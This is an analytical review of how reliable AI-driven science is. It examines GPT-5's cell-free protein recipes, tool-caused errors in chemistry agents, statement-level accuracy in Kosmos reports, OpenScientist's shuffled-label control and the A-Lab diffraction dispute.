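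GPT-5 made one valuable suggestion before it had the preprint. Cell-free reactions need building blocks for RNA, which laboratories often supply as nucleoside triphosphates (NTPs). These are ready to use but expensive. GPT-5 proposed trying the cheaper monophosphates (NMPs), which the lysate can convert into NTPs. Olsen's group had independently made the same replacement, and it was central to their savings. GPT-5 may have drawn on older papers in its training data for the idea.

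Jewett says the final recipe is "broadly similar" to his own and that it is hard to know how much his group's work helped GPT-5 (Buntz, 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*).

### Testing GPT-5's interpretations

The supplement includes an example notebook entry, with headings that cover how GPT-5 analysed earlier results, what it took from the Olsen preprint, and why it included or left out each reagent. Smith and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to summarise what it had learned from Steps 3 to 5, guided it with their own input, and calculated median titres to check its claims. They consider the explanations plausible but in need of further experiments.

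One claim is that spermidine, a small molecule that stabilises DNA and RNA, raises the titre. In Step 5, reactions with spermidine had a median titre of 0.253 g/L, compared with 0.131 g/L without it. The 95% confidence intervals are narrow and far apart, so the difference is almost certainly not due to chance.

The difference in average yield between reactions with and without spermidine could still be due to something else. GPT-5 chose the recipes and may have added spermidine mostly to those that were already good. Suppose that spermidine has no effect, and that well-buffered reactions make 0.30 g/L of protein while poorly buffered ones make 0.10 g/L. If 80% of the reactions with spermidine are well buffered, but only 20% of those without it are, the averages will be 0.26 g/L with spermidine and 0.14 g/L without. The difference between these invented averages is close to the real one.

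The best recipes give mixed support for a benefit from spermidine. C, D and F contain it, but A and B, the two cheapest in tubes, do not. A and B also had the lowest titres in 384-well plates, so spermidine might help mainly when oxygen is scarce. A laboratory could test this by running the same recipes with spermidine and with an equal volume of water in its place.

GPT-5 also concluded that more HEPES, a cheap buffer, prevents a collapse in titre by keeping the pH steady. In Step 4, the median titre was 0.057 g/L in reactions with only the HEPES in the base buffer and 0.177 g/L in those with a large added dose. This comparison has the same weakness as the spermidine comparison. The explanation also depends on the pH at the end of the reaction, but the methods don't describe measuring it.

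Acid could also affect the measurement, because green fluorescent protein glows less at low pH. A poorly buffered reaction might then appear to contain less protein than it does. The robots diluted each reaction fourfold with buffered saline before the final reading, which should reduce this effect.

The data better support another of GPT-5's conclusions, that guanine and ribose can replace GMP, one of the four NMPs, without lowering the titre. Recipe A contains no GMP and still made 3.04 g/L in tubes. One successful recipe is enough to show that a reaction works without an ingredient, but showing that an ingredient helps requires a comparison in which nothing else changes. Olsen's group had already reported the same replacement, so by then GPT-5 could have read about it in the preprint.

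GPT-5's predictions about which reagents would matter were less successful. When the team asked it to rank its suggestions, it put acetyl phosphate second and a small amount of potassium phosphate fifteenth. The six best recipes all contain potassium phosphate, and only one contains acetyl phosphate, at a low concentration. The preprint may partly explain the potassium phosphate in the final recipes, because Olsen's recipe also contains it.

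### How an error carries forward

In an autonomous laboratory, the next experiment may depend on a wrong interpretation before a person can read it in a report and question it. Mukherjee (2026) raised this problem in a September BioPharma Dive article, *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, using the example of a chemistry agent that had to determine whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile system.

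*ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) includes the same question among its error cases, so it is probably the underlying study. The agent gave a prediction tool the molecule's structure, written as a line of text. The tool rejected the text as invalid, and the agent tried to convert it to a standard form. The agent eventually answered yes, but the correct answer was no. A drug programme might drop the compound because of this answer, and then no later experiment would reveal the mistake.

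Yu and colleagues ran their agent on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its scores are out of date, but the sources of its errors are still instructive. The team reviewed the GPT-4o version's failures with a chemistry expert. On specialised tasks, such as predicting side effects or reaction products, more than 99% of the 102 errors came from the tools, mostly neural networks that are sometimes wrong. The agent chose the right tool and passed on its wrong answer. On general chemistry questions, more than 90% of the 64 errors were in the agent's reasoning, and the observed ones were small slips midway through an otherwise sound method. A reviewer who checked only whether the agent's method was sensible would have missed both kinds of error.

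Some of the failures that Le and colleagues found in drug-discovery tasks also began with an early choice. In one, an agent had two sets of measurements from the same mass-spectrometry run and analysed the wrong set, so even careful later calculations could not produce the right answer.

Agents don't always go back to an early step when later ones fail. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that had to predict the product of a reaction and then calculate the product's properties. It treated its first prediction as reliable, and when it had trouble with the property tools, it repeated similar queries instead of reconsidering the product. The proposed alternative is a different type of language model that can revise earlier parts of its plan and insert a check before the calculations.

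*From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) measured how a faulty tool affects decisions. Biomni, a biomedical research agent, had to choose which of 2,009 compounds should go on to further testing, using predictions of whether each one blocks hERG, a channel in heart cells whose blockage can cause dangerous heart rhythms. The researchers compared predictions from a healthy tool with those from altered versions. In the more severe case, six of eight altered sets of predictions changed which compounds made the top 402.

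The agent applied the stated rule correctly to the numbers it received, and it did not call the prediction tool again in any of the runs that the researchers checked for this. Across 1,407 decisions to send a compound for a laboratory test of the channel, the faulty predictions removed only six and added six. The list contained 351 known blockers both before and after the fault, so a summary of its overall quality would not have revealed that some compounds had been replaced.

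In a closed loop, each conclusion also affects which data the laboratory collects next, which can make some mistakes hard to correct. If GPT-5 wrongly decides that a reagent helps, it will use that reagent again, and later plates may show no benefit. But if it wrongly decides that a reagent does harm, it will stop using it and never collect the evidence that could correct the mistake. With a CV of 40%, a single comparison could often make a useful reagent look harmful.

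A good reagent can be rejected because of the vessel it was tested in. GPT-5 worked mostly with results from 384-well plates, and the team chose recipes from those plates to retest in tubes. A recipe that did poorly in plates but would have done very well in tubes might never have been retested. Recipe A came last of the six in plates, so another recipe that did only slightly worse there could have been even cheaper in tubes.

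The plate with only glucose and ribose could have misled the model in a similar way. Its result of zero protein looks like evidence against those recipes, but a coding error caused it. Smith and colleagues found the error after the run and don't report whether the zeros influenced any later design.

A laboratory can make such errors easier to correct by using part of every plate to test its assumptions. It could repeat the best recipe from the previous round unchanged, which would show whether new materials had shifted all the results. It could also run that recipe with each reagent the model identified as essential removed in turn, and with one or two reagents the model ruled out added. Six such recipes would fill about 8% of a 78-recipe plate. These results would make a human checkpoint between rounds more useful, because the reviewer could compare the model's explanation with an experiment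 designed to test it.

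## Kosmos and the accuracy of each statement in a report

Kosmos is a system that analyses datasets and writes reports on what they mean. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), who developed the system, had scientists check 102 statements from three of its reports. The scientists judged 79.4% of the statements accurate, but the share was much lower for interpretations than for calculations. Smith and colleagues reported no error rate for GPT-5's notebook entries.

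### How Kosmos works

Edison Scientific, a commercial spin-off of the research organisation FutureHouse, released Kosmos in November 2025 at $200 per run. A scientist supplies a dataset and a research objective, and Kosmos works on them for up to 12 hours.

Kosmos works in cycles of up to ten tasks. Some agents write and run code on the dataset, while others search for and read papers. It then adds summaries of their results to a shared store, which the developers call a world model, and uses the store to choose the next tasks. A language model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so without the store, earlier findings would be lost during a long investigation. In an average run, the agents complete 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, execute 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers.

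At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports. Every statement in them links to a paper or to a Jupyter notebook, a file that holds code and its output.

People still have to prepare the data, because Kosmos accepts only about 5 GB and does poorly with raw images or sequencing files. In preliminary runs for three of the published case studies, the findings changed when people processed the input differently.

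### From mouse brains to a conclusion

One run used data from a then unpublished study by Kamal and colleagues on how cooling protects the brain. The team activated nerve cells that regulate body temperature in two groups of mice. Six mice cooled into a torpor-like state, while five stayed warm because they were housed at 36 °C. Six control mice had no activation. Cooling reduced brain injury, but activation without cooling did not. To find out why, the team froze the brains 30 minutes after activation and measured small molecules with a mass spectrometer.

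Kosmos received the table of measurements and a request to identify metabolic changes that might explain the protection. It went from the table to a conclusion in five steps:

1. It checked the group sizes and the variation between replicates, then took logarithms because the values covered a very wide range.
2. It compared the groups and found that the molecules that differed most often belonged to nucleotide metabolism. Nucleotides are the building blocks of DNA and RNA.
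3. Within that pathway, it found that raw materials such as adenine and cytidine had fallen in the cooled mice, while three nucleotides (IMP, CMP and UMP) had risen.
4. It found papers that describe nucleotide salvage, in which cells rebuild nucleotides from used parts, as a way to save energy in the cold or when oxygen is scarce.
5. It considered whether the cells had made the nucleotides from scratch instead. The starting materials for that process did not correlate strongly with the nucleotides, so Kosmos ruled it out and concluded that salvage had increased.

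Kosmos's calculations closely matched those of Kamal and colleagues. Nine of the top 15 molecules were the same in both analyses, and the sizes of the changes agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). The match supports the accuracy of Kosmos's arithmetic, but it adds no new evidence about cooling because both analyses used the same 17 mice.

The fifth step is the weakest. The level of a nucleotide depends on how fast cells make it and how fast they use it. As Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge, the dataset contains levels at a single moment and no rates, so Kosmos could not definitively rule out new synthesis. The lack of rates also weakens the claim about salvage, because nucleotides would also build up if the cold cells used them more slowly. Kamal and colleagues also suggested that salvage had increased, but their agreement doesn't settle the question, which could be resolved by an experiment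 that followed labelled molecules over time.

### How scientists judged 102 statements

The 102 statements came from three reports that the developers considered representative. The paper does not explain how they chose these reports, although the instructions for evaluators of the mouse-brain report describe its statements as a random sample.

Evaluators received the report and the dataset but could not see the linked notebooks or papers, so they had to find their own evidence. "Accurate" meant something different for each type of statement, as the table shows. Mitchener and colleagues give only percentages, but just one way of dividing the 102 statements fits all three percentages. I used the resulting counts to calculate the 95% Wilson intervals in the last column.

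| Type of statement | What counted as accurate | Judged accurate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | The evaluator's own analysis supported the central idea, even if the numbers differed slightly | 47 of 55 (85.5%) | 74–92% |
| Literature | The evaluator found support in published papers, and no part was obviously wrong | 23 of 28 (82.1%) | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | The statement followed reasonably from the report's results, which the evaluator assumed to be correct | 11 of 19 (57.9%) | 36–77% |
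| All | | 81 of 102 (79.4%) | 71–86% |

With only 19 interpretations, the true accuracy could be well below half or above three quarters. The gap in accuracy between interpretation and data analysis is probably real, since a gap this large would appear only about one time in fifty if the two were equally accurate. Both calculations treat the statements as independent, but statements in one report often share data and mistakes, so the real uncertainty is larger.

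The score for interpretations covers only the reasoning, because evaluators were told to assume that the results were right. They could therefore approve an interpretation of a wrong result. If an interpretation depends on one calculated result, and errors in calculation and reasoning are unrelated, the chance that both the result and the reasoning are sound is 0.855 × 0.579, or about 50%. The chance would be lower for interpretations that depend on several results.

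Evaluators could also answer "unsure". The team reviewed those answers, and if a statement was unclear or incomplete, they clarified the wording or added information and asked for a definite verdict. An ordinary reader would not have this help. The paper does not report how often evaluators received it, how many scientists judged each statement, or how well they agreed. Agreement matters most for interpretations, because two experts could reasonably differ on what follows from a result.

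The abstract describes the evaluators as independent. The paper does not name them, but it credits ten of its co-authors with scientific evaluation of Kosmos's output. That credit may refer to this test or to a separate survey about the value of the findings.

The company's announcement, *Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025), gives the overall result as "79.4% of its conclusions are accurate". But 83 of the 102 statements reported a calculation or summarised literature. The other 19 were conclusions in the usual sense, and 57.9% of them were accurate.

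### Valid citations and unjustified conclusions

Each statement in a Kosmos report links to code or a paper, so a reader can trace its source. Software can check parts of that link, such as whether a number matches the notebook. But the source may still not justify the statement, and the published examples show several ways this can happen.

One statement about the mouse brains concerned polyunsaturated fats, which keep cell membranes flexible in the cold. These fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane lipid in the cooled mice and 30.0% in the warm mice, and Kosmos reported the difference as significant. It concluded that the cooled mice had remodelled their membranes, which could help preserve their function. The evaluator rejected this, partly because the controls were in between, at 30.6%, and did not differ significantly from either group.

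The control value further weakens the explanation, because nearly two thirds of the gap came from the warm mice falling below the controls and only a third from the cooled mice rising above them. The statistical significance also depends on the choice of test. If the published ± values are standard deviations for six cooled and five warm mice, an ordinary t-test gives a p-value of about 0.04, but Welch's test, which allows for unequal variation, gives about 0.07. A reader who checked the notebook might find every average correct and still have little reason to believe in remodelling.

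In another case, the calculation itself was wrong. Kosmos reported a very strong negative correlation between these fats and carnosine, a small molecule found in the brain. The evaluator found only a weak one (p ≈ 0.3) and suspected that the agent had mixed up the values of some mice. Checking the sentence against its code would not reveal such a mix-up, because the two could still agree.

Even a statement that the evaluator reproduced exactly can mislead. Kosmos reported that the correlation between betaine and carnosine "lost significance" after it controlled for a third molecule, falling from 0.910 to 0.744 (p = 0.149). Those numbers are consistent with a sample of six mice. A correlation of 0.744 is still strong, but a sample that small provides too little data to confirm it, so it would be wrong to infer that the link had disappeared.

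Citations to papers can fail in a similar way. Kosmos stated that carnosine has specialised roles at the cell membrane, where it binds metals and removes certain harmful molecules. Carnosine does bind metals, so a paper showing this would be a valid citation. But the evaluator pointed out that carnosine dissolves in water, which argues against a special role at the membrane, and that it is known mainly for removing a different kind of molecule.

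A subtler example comes from a study of heart scarring in which Kosmos used inherited differences in protein levels to look for proteins that might cause or prevent scarring. Of the 32 proteins it identified, 31 also appeared in a human analysis, and the protein SOD2 appeared protective in both. Kosmos then proposed that a genetic variant affects SOD2 by disrupting the site where miR-222, a short regulatory RNA, attaches to SOD2's messenger RNA. Published work supports the attachment but not the claim about the variant. It does not give the exact position where miR-222 attaches, and the variant lies outside every site that current databases predict.

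Very large datasets create the opposite problem from a sample of six mice, because even trivial differences become statistically significant. Kosmos compared nerve cells from five species and found that, after scaling, their measurements fell on nearly the same curve. It then tested for any difference between the distributions, found a significant one, and concluded that they were not similar. Mitchener and colleagues call this conclusion erroneous.

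"Kosmos: An AI Scientist for Autonomous Discovery" attributes the low accuracy of the system's interpretations to its tendency to confuse statistical significance with scientific value. The paper's evaluators also noticed that Kosmos often makes claims that are too strong.

Testing an interpretation may also require a new experiment, as in the enzyme example. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that biomedical tests are slow and expensive and may only partly answer the question, whereas a computer can often check a proposed mathematical solution almost immediately and at negligible cost.

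### The developers' case

The developers argue that Kosmos can be valuable without always being right, because it explores widely and finds things that people can verify. Three of their seven published cases reproduce human findings. Besides the mouse-brain result, Kosmos identified humidity during a heating step as the main influence on the efficiency of a type of solar cell, and found the same mathematical pattern in the connections between nerve cells that researchers had reported in an earlier preprint.

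The mouse-brain case is good evidence against memorisation, because nobody had published the result when Kosmos ran. The preprint on nerve cells was public and could have been in the training data, so the team repeated that run with older models and again reproduced the preprint's main findings. In the solar-cell data, Kosmos also found that the current fell as solvent vapour increased, which the original researchers had not reported but later confirmed.

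People contributed more to some of these results than the word "autonomous" suggests. The solar-cell prompt included a warning that Kosmos had previously miscalculated one measure of performance and an instruction to prefer the researchers' values. In a study of Alzheimer's disease, the team preferred the findings from cycle 8 of a 35-cycle run, rewrote the titles and summaries of those findings, and had Kosmos produce the final report from the rewritten versions. The seven cases are also selected successes, so they can't be used to estimate how often Kosmos succeeds.

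The developers also argue that Kosmos saves time. Seven scientists who had supplied research objectives estimated that the findings of a 20-cycle run would have taken them 6.14 months on average (standard deviation 2.49 months). Rodriques and Hinks call such estimates "intrinsically suspect" and add that the human work behind each of the three reproduced findings took about four months.

The developers also use Kosmos's activity to estimate how long a scientist would need to do the same work. Reading 1,500 papers at 15 minutes each would take 375 hours, and running 166 data analyses at two hours each would take 332 hours. Together that is about 4.1 months of full-time work. This assumes that a scientist would need to do all of it, but an expert would skip many of the papers and analyses. The developers say that Kosmos often goes down "rabbit holes" and pursues statistically significant but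 irrelevant findings, and that longer runs make this more likely, yet their estimate includes those hours as saved work.

None of the estimates subtracts the time needed to check the reports. Mitchener and colleagues say that picking out the valuable discoveries is slow and takes considerable expertise, and they know of no automated method that can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

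Edison has since rebuilt the system. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, May 2026) describes a version that writes its own code for most tasks, discusses the approach with the user and responds to feedback during the work. Scientists could not intervene during a run of the older version, so the change could help them stop a bad line of inquiry early. Several drug companies use the new version. The article gives no new accuracy figures, and the 2025 figures may not apply to the rebuilt system.

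### A test against random genes

In a small outside test, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, checked three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation against chance by comparing the genes it had chosen with thousands of random choices from the same data. They judged one hypothesis false, one uncertain and one partly well supported.

The hypothesis they judged false was that the activity of five DNA-repair genes before irradiation predicts how strongly cells respond to it. Across four cell lines the correlation was −0.40, and 76% of random five-gene sets had a correlation at least as strong. "Unsupported" would be a fairer verdict than "false", because four cell lines are too few to tell. Chance alone would put four cell lines in exactly the same order, or exactly the reverse order, on gene activity and response one time in twelve.

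The uncertain result was a set of 12 genes meant to predict the return of prostate cancer after treatment. Among 248 patients, it ranked pairs correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fewer than 2% of random gene sets did as well, but 37% had an equally large estimated effect on risk.

The third hypothesis named two genes. One did no better than many random genes. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70 with part of the radiation response across 16 breast cancer cell lines, and only 39 of 10,000 random genes matched it. Nusrat and Nusrat consider this well supported. But if Kosmos found CDO1 by searching thousands of genes for strong correlations, the search would produce a gene near the top of the ranking by chance. The test also reused the data that suggested the hypothesis. Measuring CDO1 in new cell lines would provide much stronger evidence.

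### OpenScientist

OpenScientist is an open-source system that, like Kosmos, alternates between data analysis and literature search. In *OpenScientist*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had experts review the results. Roberts and three coauthors are also among the Kosmos paper's authors. The preprint dates from March 2026, and a version with five case studies appeared in Nature Medicine in November, according to Frontier's *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (2026). The preprint does not score individual statements, so it cannot confirm or correct the Kosmos percentages, but it describes specific errors in more detail.

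In one case, OpenScientist analysed blood tests and brain scans from 325 people to find the best blood marker for amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. It picked the same marker as a separate human analysis, and every reported result matched its code.

This result took ten runs. In early runs, OpenScientist read blank cells as zeros, so it counted people without a scan result as having no amyloid build-up. It also treated duplicate records as different people, used a cutoff from the literature instead of the study's own, and applied the findings to the whole study, although the file covered only the participants who had scans. The team corrected these errors by rewriting the prompt and cleaning the data. The perfect match could not have revealed the error with blank cells, because a result calculated from blanks read as zeros would also match its code.

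Another case used data on gene activity in human brain cells with and without the protein tangles typical of Alzheimer's disease. An expert recalculated the changes in activity and found nearly the same values (correlation 0.983). OpenScientist also reported a "fundamental discovery" about how the cells control acidity in the compartments where they break down waste. Its explanation included the gene TMEM175, whose activity had fallen by only about 1%. The change was statistically significant, but the analysis treated many cells from eight donors as independent samples, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. OpenScientist mentioned this limitation and checked whether the donors agreed, but it did not suggest a statistical model that would correct for it.

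Roberts and colleagues also found that the final report drew on summaries of earlier steps without returning to the data. If a summary contains an error or leaves out a qualification, the same flaw can therefore appear in the conclusion, even if the original calculation was correct.

The most revealing test used a negative control. OpenScientist had proposed four hypotheses about how multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, develops from milder conditions. The team asked it to test them on data from 162 other samples and on a copy of that data in which they had secretly shuffled the disease-stage labels. Any pattern linked to stage in the shuffled copy had to come from chance or from other structure in the data.

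OpenScientist supported three of the hypotheses in the real data. For the shuffled copy, the preprint's results section reports no support for those three, but its discussion contradicts this by stating that some hypotheses remained statistically supported. OpenScientist found 6,653 differences in gene activity between stages in the real data and 582 in the shuffled copy, where a well-controlled analysis would usually find few or none.

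It rejected the remaining hypothesis, that the most important change occurs between the first and second precursor stages, in both datasets. In the real data, 615 genes differed between healthy samples and the first stage, compared with 268 between the first and second stages. In the shuffled copy, the first number was again larger, at 112 compared with 27. Roberts and colleagues present this agreement as "a genuine biological insight", but the shuffled labels contain no information about disease. The pattern might instead reflect the number of samples in each group, since larger groups produce more significant differences.

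OpenScientist reported that the signal in the shuffled copy was 6.9 times weaker relative to the noise. It did not detect that the labels were wrong, and it recommended processing the data differently "to recover biological signal".

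## The A-Lab dispute over X-ray diffraction data

The best-known case of outside experts reinterpreting an autonomous laboratory's data concerns the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which uses robots to make inorganic powders. The disputed data came from X-ray diffraction, a method for identifying crystals. Machine learning methods other than LLMs analysed the diffraction patterns, so the case does not show how often LLMs make mistakes. But any automated analysis can run into the same problem, because several explanations can fit the same data.

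In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the published data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the compounds was new. Nature published a correction to the original paper in January 2026. The current version, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports that the lab made 36 of 57 targets and no longer calls them novel.

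### What a diffraction pattern shows

The atoms in a crystal form a block, called the unit cell, that repeats in every direction. When X-rays hit the crystal, each layer of atoms reflects a little of the beam. The reflections from layers a distance d apart reinforce one another only at angles where

2d · sin θ = λ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. An instrument scans through the angles and records a peak wherever the reflections add up. By convention, plots give the angle as 2θ.

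Peak positions depend on the size and shape of the unit cell. Peak heights depend on which atoms occupy which sites, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

To identify a powder, chemists usually compare its pattern with those of candidate structures. In Rietveld refinement, software calculates the whole pattern for a candidate, or for a mixture of several, and adjusts details such as the cell size and the proportions until the calculated curve is as close as possible to the measured one. A common measure of the remaining misfit is

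Rwp = √[Σ w(observed − calculated)² / Σ w(observed)²]

The sums run over all measured points, and the weight w is larger for points measured more precisely. A low Rwp means the candidate fits well, but another candidate may fit equally well.

Ordered and disordered versions of a compound are especially easy to confuse. In compositional disorder, different elements are scattered at random over the same sites, as sodium and potassium can be in a mixed crystal of sodium chloride and potassium chloride. In an ordered compound, each element has its own sites, which often produces extra peaks in the diffraction pattern. These peaks are weak when the elements have similar numbers of electrons. Tin has 50 and antimony has 51, so X-ray diffraction reveals little about which of them occupies which site.

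### How the A-Lab judged success

Szymanski and colleagues chose their targets from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. They took compounds marked as theoretical, meaning the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of known crystals, had no matching entry. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because its calculations cannot place a fraction of an atom on a site. A calculated ordered compound could therefore look new even if chemists had made the disordered version decades earlier.

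For each target, robots mixed the starting powders, heated them, ground the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. A neural network then identified the compounds in the sample. The team had trained it on diffraction patterns simulated from known crystals and from the target's calculated structure. The network made 100 predictions, each with a random half of its connections switched off, and the share that agreed was used as its confidence score. A high score doesn't guarantee that the correct structure was among those the network could choose from.

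A second program then checked the result by Rietveld refinement. According to their supplement, Szymanski and colleagues trained it by rewarding it for reducing Rwp in as few steps as possible. They used eight patterns from samples of a single compound, Li₂MnO₃. In a test on three mixtures of two other compounds, the program recovered roughly the right proportions. This was a narrow test for a laboratory whose targets contained 33 elements and whose products were often mixtures.

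If the target made up more than half of the sample, the A-Lab stopped working on it. Otherwise, it tried other recipes until none were left. The 41 reported successes nevertheless included seven targets that never made up more than half of a sample.

When the automated refinement fitted badly, researchers examined the pattern by hand. If they suspected disorder, they fitted a disordered version of the target instead. They still counted the synthesis as a success if that version had the same crystal structure and overall composition as the target.

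### The reanalysis

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis on social media soon after the article appeared. Chemistry World (2024) reports that Leslie Schoop, a materials chemist at Princeton University, then suggested that they work together on a fuller analysis.

Their team used digitising software to convert the plots in the article's supplement back into numbers. The software had trouble with the green dots that marked the measurements, so the team recovered the measurements by adding the calculated curve to the plotted difference between measurement and calculation. They then fitted known compounds to many of the recovered patterns, using the same refinement software as the A-Lab.

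Leeman and colleagues examined the 41 reported successes and two more compounds that people had made by reheating samples or raising the temperature. For 36 of these 43 compounds, the A-Lab team had reported that the target made up more than half of the sample. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of those 36.

| Error | Compounds affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is very poor and often misses strong peaks | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆: several clear peaks have no explanation |
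| The fitted structure is not the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄: the prediction is ordered, but the fitted structure is disordered |
| Nothing shows that the metals are ordered, and a disordered version is already known | 24 | MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄: ordering would add a peak at 9.3°, but the scan began at 10° |
| The compound was already in the ICSD | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆: chemists reported it in 1993 |

The numbers add up to more than 36 because some compounds had several errors.

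For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, Leeman and colleagues could explain all the obvious peaks with four known compounds. Two were leftover starting materials. The others were BaSnO₃, at 44% of the sample by weight, and BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃, the disordered version of the target, at 21%. If this fit is right, the sample fell short of the A-Lab's 50% threshold even when the disordered version counts as the target.

Leeman and colleagues accepted only three of the 58 targets, or 5%, as correctly made. Other researchers had already reported all three, so none was new, though Szymanski and colleagues note that the report of one, CaFe₂P₂O₉, as a natural mineral appeared only after they had submitted their article.

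The case against the claimed compounds is stronger for some than for others. An ordered version of Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂ would produce a very strong peak at 17.9°, and the absence of that peak is good evidence that the sample was not ordered. For Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, however, the ordered and disordered patterns are almost identical, so the data can't rule out either one. Leeman and colleagues choose the known disordered compound because it explains the pattern without assuming anything new. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a new compound, but it shows only that the discovery was unproven.

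The reanalysis also has technical limits. The team worked from digitised plots, which are less accurate than the original files, and had to estimate the shape of the peaks because they did not know the instrument's settings. For many of the phosphates, they matched the pattern to known compounds but did not do a full refinement. They do not claim their fits are final.

### Two readings of Mg₃NiO₄

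The two teams disagreed more about the significance of the Mg₃NiO₄ pattern than about the pattern itself. In the predicted ordered structure, nickel occupies the corners of a cube and magnesium the centres of its faces, with oxygen in between. In the disordered structure, each of these metal sites has a 75% chance of holding magnesium and a 25% chance of holding nickel.

The cube's edge is 4.203 Å (about 0.42 nanometres) long. Copper X-rays, the usual laboratory type, have a wavelength of 1.541 Å. Layers one full edge apart would therefore produce a peak at 2θ = 21.1°, because sin θ = 1.541 / (2 × 4.203) = 0.183.

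Another layer of atoms lies halfway between each pair of these layers, and its reflection is exactly out of step with theirs. In the disordered structure, every layer has the same average composition, so the reflections cancel and there is no peak. In the ordered structure, layers with equal amounts of nickel and magnesium alternate with layers that contain only magnesium. The reflections then cancel only partly, because nickel has 28 electrons and magnesium has 12. A peak at 21.1° would show that the metals were ordered.

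The A-Lab's pattern has no peak at 21.1°. The file Szymanski and colleagues published with it also contains a disordered structure, although the Materials Project target was ordered.

The size of the cube also gives an estimate of the composition. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same structure and can mix in any proportion. As the share of nickel rises, the edge shrinks in a nearly straight line from 4.214 Å for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 Å for pure nickel oxide. This relation is called Vegard's law. The estimated share of nickel among the metals is

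(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) = 0.26

The formula Mg₃NiO₄ requires 0.25, so the sample very probably had the intended composition.

Szymanski and colleagues counted this as a success because they had made a material with the right composition and basic structure. Leeman and colleagues saw it as a mixed crystal of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, a family of materials that chemists had studied for many years. The corrected supplement supports Leeman and colleagues on this point, since it lists a 1992 study by Feng and Seehra that covers the same composition.

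The A-Lab did not make the sample by itself either. Its attempt at 1,000 °C failed, and people then reground the product and reheated it for four hours. Both teams could probably accept that the sample is a disordered magnesium nickel oxide in which about a quarter of the metal is nickel, but the diffraction pattern could not support calling it "novel".

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the two leaders of the A-Lab project, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he presented additional data that he believed confirmed the syntheses. He also wrote, "We have no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", and said that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

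According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, the new evidence shows that the compounds contained the right ingredients. Such evidence can't answer the main objection, because the ordered and disordered versions of a compound contain the same elements in the same amounts. A sample's average composition can also match the target's formula when the sample is a mixture of known compounds.

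The correction came nearly 26 months after the original article. It changed both the count and the meaning of the claim.

| | Original article (2023) | Leeman and colleagues (2024) | Corrected article (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 58 | 57 |
| Counted as made | 41 (71%) | 3 (5%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | None | No separate count | 4 |
| Claim about novelty | "Novel" materials | No new materials | New to the A-Lab's recipe software |

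The corrected article's 36 successes are a different set from the 36 compounds in the table of errors. The table included two compounds that people had made and left out those below the 50% mark. Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, the target removed from the list, is one that Leeman and colleagues had identified as a disordered compound described in 1970.

In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported making 52 of the 58 targets. Their corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or related materials for 44 of the 57 targets. In the corrected article, they also state that a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success.

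For the correction, the team refined the patterns by hand and checked whether known compounds could explain the peaks. In 36 cases, they got a satisfactory fit only when they included the target. In four others, the patterns of the target and known compounds were too similar to tell apart. The new fits address some of the criticism about poor refinement, and Leeman and colleagues could not have assessed them in 2024. But "the target" now includes disordered versions, so the fits are compatible with the view that many of the samples were known disordered materials.

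Leeman and colleagues concluded in 2024 that automated Rietveld refinement was not yet reliable. The other automated systems they discuss were designed for more modest tasks, such as matching a pattern to a list of calculated structures or identifying a crystal's symmetry. The corrected article maintains that the A-Lab's software is generally reliable at identifying the main compound in a sample but may not fully identify mixtures. It recommends adding other measurements, such as electron microscopy.

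### Why outsiders could find the errors

The critics could test the claims because Szymanski and colleagues had published their diffraction patterns and structure files. Leeman and colleagues used a program called FINDSYM to work out the symmetry of each structure from its file. For Mg₃NiO₄ and several other compounds, the symmetry did not match that of the proposed compound, which showed that the fitted structure differed from the predicted one. FINDSYM could not detect the difference for MgCuP₂O₇, because the ordered and disordered versions of that compound have the same symmetry.

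Plots are a poor substitute for the original data, however. A laboratory that wants a meaningful review of an automated interpretation should make access to the following a condition of that review:

- the original measurement file and the instrument's settings
- the exact structure or model that the software fitted
- the alternatives it tried, with their fits
- the results it classed as failures

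The A-Lab published data only for its successful syntheses, so an outsider can look for false successes but can't check whether the software missed a target in a failed sample. Without the underlying data, a reviewer can judge only whether a report sounds plausible.

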